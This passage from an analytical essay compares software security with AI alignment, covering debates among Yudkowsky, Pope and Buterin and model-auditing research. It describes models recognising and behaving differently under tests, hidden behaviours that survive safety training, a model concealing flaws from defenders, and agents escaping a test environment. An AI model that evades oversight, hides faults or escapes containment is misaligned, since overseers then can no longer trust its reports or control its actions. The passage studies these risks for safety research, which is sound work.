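The explanation that defenders were quick is much weaker for small open-source projects. Most flaws reported to them in bulk remain unfixed, and nobody has shown that attackers ignored those flaws because of quick repairs.

The other explanation is that attackers have not yet used models at scale, or have used them in ways the catalogues miss. Writing an exploit is only one step of an intrusion, and criminals who already make money from stolen passwords and year-old flaws have little reason to spend $1,000 on a new one. If organizations repair only a quarter of the flaws they know attackers are using, criminals have plenty of old ones to choose from. Espionage groups do have reason to use new flaws, but would save them for a few valuable targets, where the flaws might stay hidden for years. One study found that zero-day attacks lasted an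 average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw. If that still holds, much of what attackers found in the summer of 2026 would not appear in any catalogue until 2027.

Lbath and colleagues conclude that the records are not yet enough to distinguish these explanations. The evidence favours the first for browsers and operating systems with paid security teams, and the second for neglected software, where reports accumulate and few people look for intrusions. Tracking the backlog could help distinguish them. If attackers are just slow, flaws that maintainers have known about for months without fixing should start to appear in CISA's catalogue, and anyone could check the dates against Anthropic's ledger once the details become public. Attackers who use a model to exploit older, well-known flaws would be harder to detect this way, because the catalogue already lists those flaws.

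## What the record means for arguments about AI alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who check them. Some researchers use computer security to argue that this is harder than it looks. When people attack a defense and fail, they show only that it can resist attackers of human ability. A safety measure that people judge sound may therefore fail against a more capable AI, much as OpenBSD's network code passed decades of expert review before a model found a vulnerability in it.

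### The argument from optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the reasoning in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). In this fictional dialogue, a security professional explains why secure software is harder to write than software that merely works. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible inputs. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to construct one.

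Amber takes this to mean that the problem is a clever adversary. Coral replies that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Any process that selects strongly for unusual results will reach states the designer never imagined, whether or not anyone intends harm. The sixteen-year-old FFmpeg flaw that fuzzers missed and a model found is close to Coral's example.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes two ways of defending a system. An "ordinary paranoid" thinks of attacks and blocks each one. For example, to protect a password file, this person encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. But an attacker who can read one hidden file can probably read the other, so even seven hidden keys add little. The better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, which lets the computer check a password without keeping a copy. The system's safety then no longer depends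 on keeping the file secret.

For AI, this means a developer should not count on a system improving slowly enough for an operator to press a stop button. Instead, the system should pause after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person's approval. Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, however confident they are that their defenses will make it fail.

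The vulnerability record supports much of this argument. Measures that rule out a kind of flaw, such as Mozilla's frozen prototypes, held up better than measures that make attacks tedious. The record also supports an exception Coral allows: an attacker's intelligence doesn't matter if the system has no bad states to find. So the argument gives a reason to doubt safety measures tested only by people, but a measure that leaves no bad states could still hold.

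Writers on recent AI hacking have mostly drawn other conclusions. David Manheim's *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* describes automated hacking as more immediate but far less severe than the existential risks people worry about. Manheim takes no position on whether defenders will eventually gain the advantage, and thinks that it may come too late to matter. The day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an administrator of the forum LessWrong wrote *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* to warn users about security on the site and elsewhere. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 21* takes Mythos Preview as evidence that very powerful AI will come soon. It considers current alignment methods probably good enough to muddle through, but with a real chance that AI kills everyone.

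### Training does not fight back

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, disputes the comparison between software security and AI alignment in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers adapt until it blocks almost none. Pope argues that a technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time is different, because nothing adapts to it. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, does not search for ways around the technique.

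This difference is real, but it doesn't make a technique that works 99% of the time safe. If developers used it on 70 models and each had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one failure. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one failure could do.

Pope also lists ways in which machine learning differs from other engineering. Developers can swap neighboring layers of a model with little loss of performance, add or remove skills by arithmetic on its weights, and often make it more robust by making it bigger. Similar changes would ruin an encryption system. But the changes Pope lists mostly weren't meant to cause a failure, and Coral's program also copes with nearly every random input. Pope's own example, ChatGPT, behaved as intended in most ordinary conversations but failed quickly against a clever user.

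Pope answers that the user does the attacking there, not the model. A person can also break under torture, Pope argues, and what matters is whether the person or the AI tries to avoid such situations. This argument works for an AI that can choose its situations, but it helps less when strangers choose the inputs. The security record applies almost directly to that part of the problem.

A commenter on Pope's post objects that training can call for caution even if it isn't hostile. Training searches possible programs for one that scores well on the training data, so the commenter argues that developers have to consider what that search might find. Pope and the commenter agree that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed. They disagree about how often training would produce one, and software flaws can't settle that because they came from programmers' mistakes.

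### Defenders with the same AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects cheap bug-finding to eventually favor defenders. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that in the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He argues that an attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs at first, but if everyone had one, developers would run it on every change and find all the bugs before release.

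This resembles the reversal in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where more search on both sides eventually helps the defender. But Buterin's evidence is thin. He cites a downward trend in bugs per thousand lines of code from a survey that an AI research tool compiled, and the trend assumes top-quality security techniques.

Buterin says two kinds of flaw would survive. Some are in components that don't matter for security. Others arise because human intentions are complicated, which makes describing what people want harder than writing the code. Buterin sets both aside because neither applies to whether an attacker can take control of a critical machine. But describing what people want is a large part of alignment, so the argument gives more hope for securing the computers that AIs run on than for giving the AIs the right goals.

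The replies to Buterin under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) mostly question who would build the defenses. Abram Demski points out that the best AIs in the scenario are allied with each other, so they could fail to produce a crucial defense or produce a poor one. Kokotajlo fears that friendly AIs six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson thinks a six-month delay is tolerable because an AI would need years to roll out the physical infrastructure for a takeover. To check for sabotage, Davidson suggests having human experts list the fifty most promising defensive projects on their own and compare their list with the AI's. Kokotajlo doubts that employees would agree on whether a missing idea was sabotage or a reasonable difference of opinion.

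The bug-finding results do not show whether this worry is justified, because defenders relied on the models to report what they found. If a model had withheld ten of Firefox's flaws in April, Mozilla would have fixed 261 instead of 271 and could not have known that any were missing.

### Running the attacker's tool first

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu criticize a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for relying on parables and analogies instead of evidence. The comparison with security is also an analogy, so it matters which of the conditions that helped software defenders also hold for a trained model. In 2026 defenders could often run the strongest search tools before attackers had them. The code stayed the same while they tested it, a sanitizer easily confirmed many faults, and a good patch removed the fault.

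Developers can search their own models for flaws before release. They can run as many tests as their resources allow and inspect the model's internals, which users of a closed model cannot do. Much of this auditing is now automated. *ANCHOR* (2026) summarizes several of the tools, including auditing agents that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4 before release. Another tool, Petri, uses one model to invent scenarios, simulate the tools in them and hold long conversations with the model being tested.

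*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools on 56 models built with hidden behaviors. Each model had one of 14 behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and did not disclose it when asked directly. An investigating agent then tried to discover the behavior. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the target, much as a fuzzer tries varied inputs.

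An automatic auditor can also be weaker than the attacker it stands in for. *ANCHOR* reports that existing auditors, when asked to play a malicious user with catastrophic aims, either refuse or fail to get the target to do the harmful work. They therefore underestimate the risk. A criminal's tools would not refuse, so a developer who wants to search before criminals do needs an auditor that won't refuse either.

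### A model that can recognize a test

A released model's weights don't change between conversations, so in that sense it is as fixed as a program. But its behavior depends on everything in its input, including signs that someone is testing it. Ordinary software seldom responds to such signs unless someone designs it to, as one Cyber Grand Challenge team did when it hid a fake flaw that was visible only in analysis tools.

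*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains why a model's ability to recognize tests matters for safety testing. A model that recognizes a test might behave well because people are watching, or badly because a simulation has no real consequences. The results could therefore make the model seem safer or more dangerous than it is, and developers use them to decide whether to release it.

Claude models appear to be getting better at recognizing tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A developer who read only these unprompted remarks would have concluded that test recognition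 was declining.

Whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tests models on hazardous tasks, both in chat and while they control a robot step by step. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole gap and arose in half of the episodes, the test would show an unsafe rate of 31.5% for a model whose rate in real use was 39%.

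The gap has other possible causes. An obviously dangerous request could both look like a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, then guessed that the testers wanted the task done, and did it. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the model's reasoning directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and other work in which the size and direction of such effects varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that benchmark results can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

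### Deciding what counts as a fault

Ptacek thought exploitation suited language models partly because each attempt plainly succeeds or fails. A sanitizer makes memory errors similarly clear, but no comparable check covers everything an AI might do wrong. Testers can check whether an agent deleted a file it should have kept, but someone has to judge whether its advice flattered the user or its research summary left out something important. Flattery and omissions resemble the logic errors that fuzzers miss.

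Testers often use another model to judge whether a model suspected a test. *SayDo* labeled episodes this way, and a second labeling model from a different family mostly agreed with the first (0.85 to 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The labels are consistent, but both labeling models read only the written reasoning, so neither could detect suspicion that the tested model didn't write down.

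*AuditBench* avoids this difficulty by implanting the faults, so the researchers know which fault each model has. But as with the planted flaws in DARPA's contests, methods that find these faults may not find ones that arise during ordinary training.

### Whether retraining removes a fault or hides it

A programmer who adds a missing length check can point to the line that stops the overflow, but a developer who retrains a model against a bad behavior has no such line to point to. The developer supplies examples, training adjusts many of the model's parameters at once, and the developer tests the result. Training can succeed by removing the behavior or by teaching the model not to show it in the situations the examples cover.

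Suppose ten of 100 models have a hidden fault and an audit catches eight. If the developer discards those eight, two of the remaining 92 models are faulty, or 2.2%. If the developer instead retrains the eight until they pass, and this fixes four but only hides the fault in the other four, six of the 100 models are faulty and all six pass the audit. Machine-written patches carry a milder form of this risk. Some passed every automatic check without fixing the cause, but a reviewer can read the patch.

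Research on models with deliberate faults shows that models can hide them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2024 study of deceptive behavior that persisted through safety training. Sheshadri and colleagues used adversarial training to stop their models from confessing, and found that better adversarial training also made the models harder to audit. Because they set out to make the models conceal something, their result doesn't show how often a developer would do this by accident. It does make a clean audit weaker evidence when the developer has trained the model against that audit.

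One way around this is to test something that training did not target. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on examples of a suspected behavior. They limit how much the model can change by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and by training only 3–25% of those parameters. A model that already has the behavior presumably needs only a small adjustment to show it, while another model would have to learn it from the start.

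The method distinguished models that looked identical in ordinary tests, even though the auditor did not know what situation triggers the hidden behavior. It also revealed hidden behaviors that nobody had implanted, in open-weight models of 27 to 35 billion parameters. But the auditor still has to guess which behavior to look for, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

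### When the system under test does the searching

OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026. Harry Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. The argument about stronger optimizers applies directly here, because a test environment is software that people designed and checked, and a model that is good at finding flaws in software can search it like any other program.

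Pope's point that the training process is not an adversary does not reduce the risk at this stage, because the danger comes from the trained agent. Even an agent that is not hostile may find a way out of its environment while searching for ways to complete a task, if leaving helps it do so.

Yudkowsky's advice is easier to apply to a test environment than to a model's values. A developer who filters an agent's network traffic assumes that the filter has no usable flaw. Running the agent on a machine with no outside network connection avoids that assumption but makes some tests less realistic. Provos's list of approved destinations is a compromise, and its safety also depends on the approved systems being secure.

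Developers also lose part of the advantage of searching for flaws first. They can have an older model attack the new model's container and then fix the flaws it finds, but the new model may be better at finding flaws than anything they used to test the container. An early version of the new model could do the testing, but developers would have to run it in a container that only weaker models had tested.
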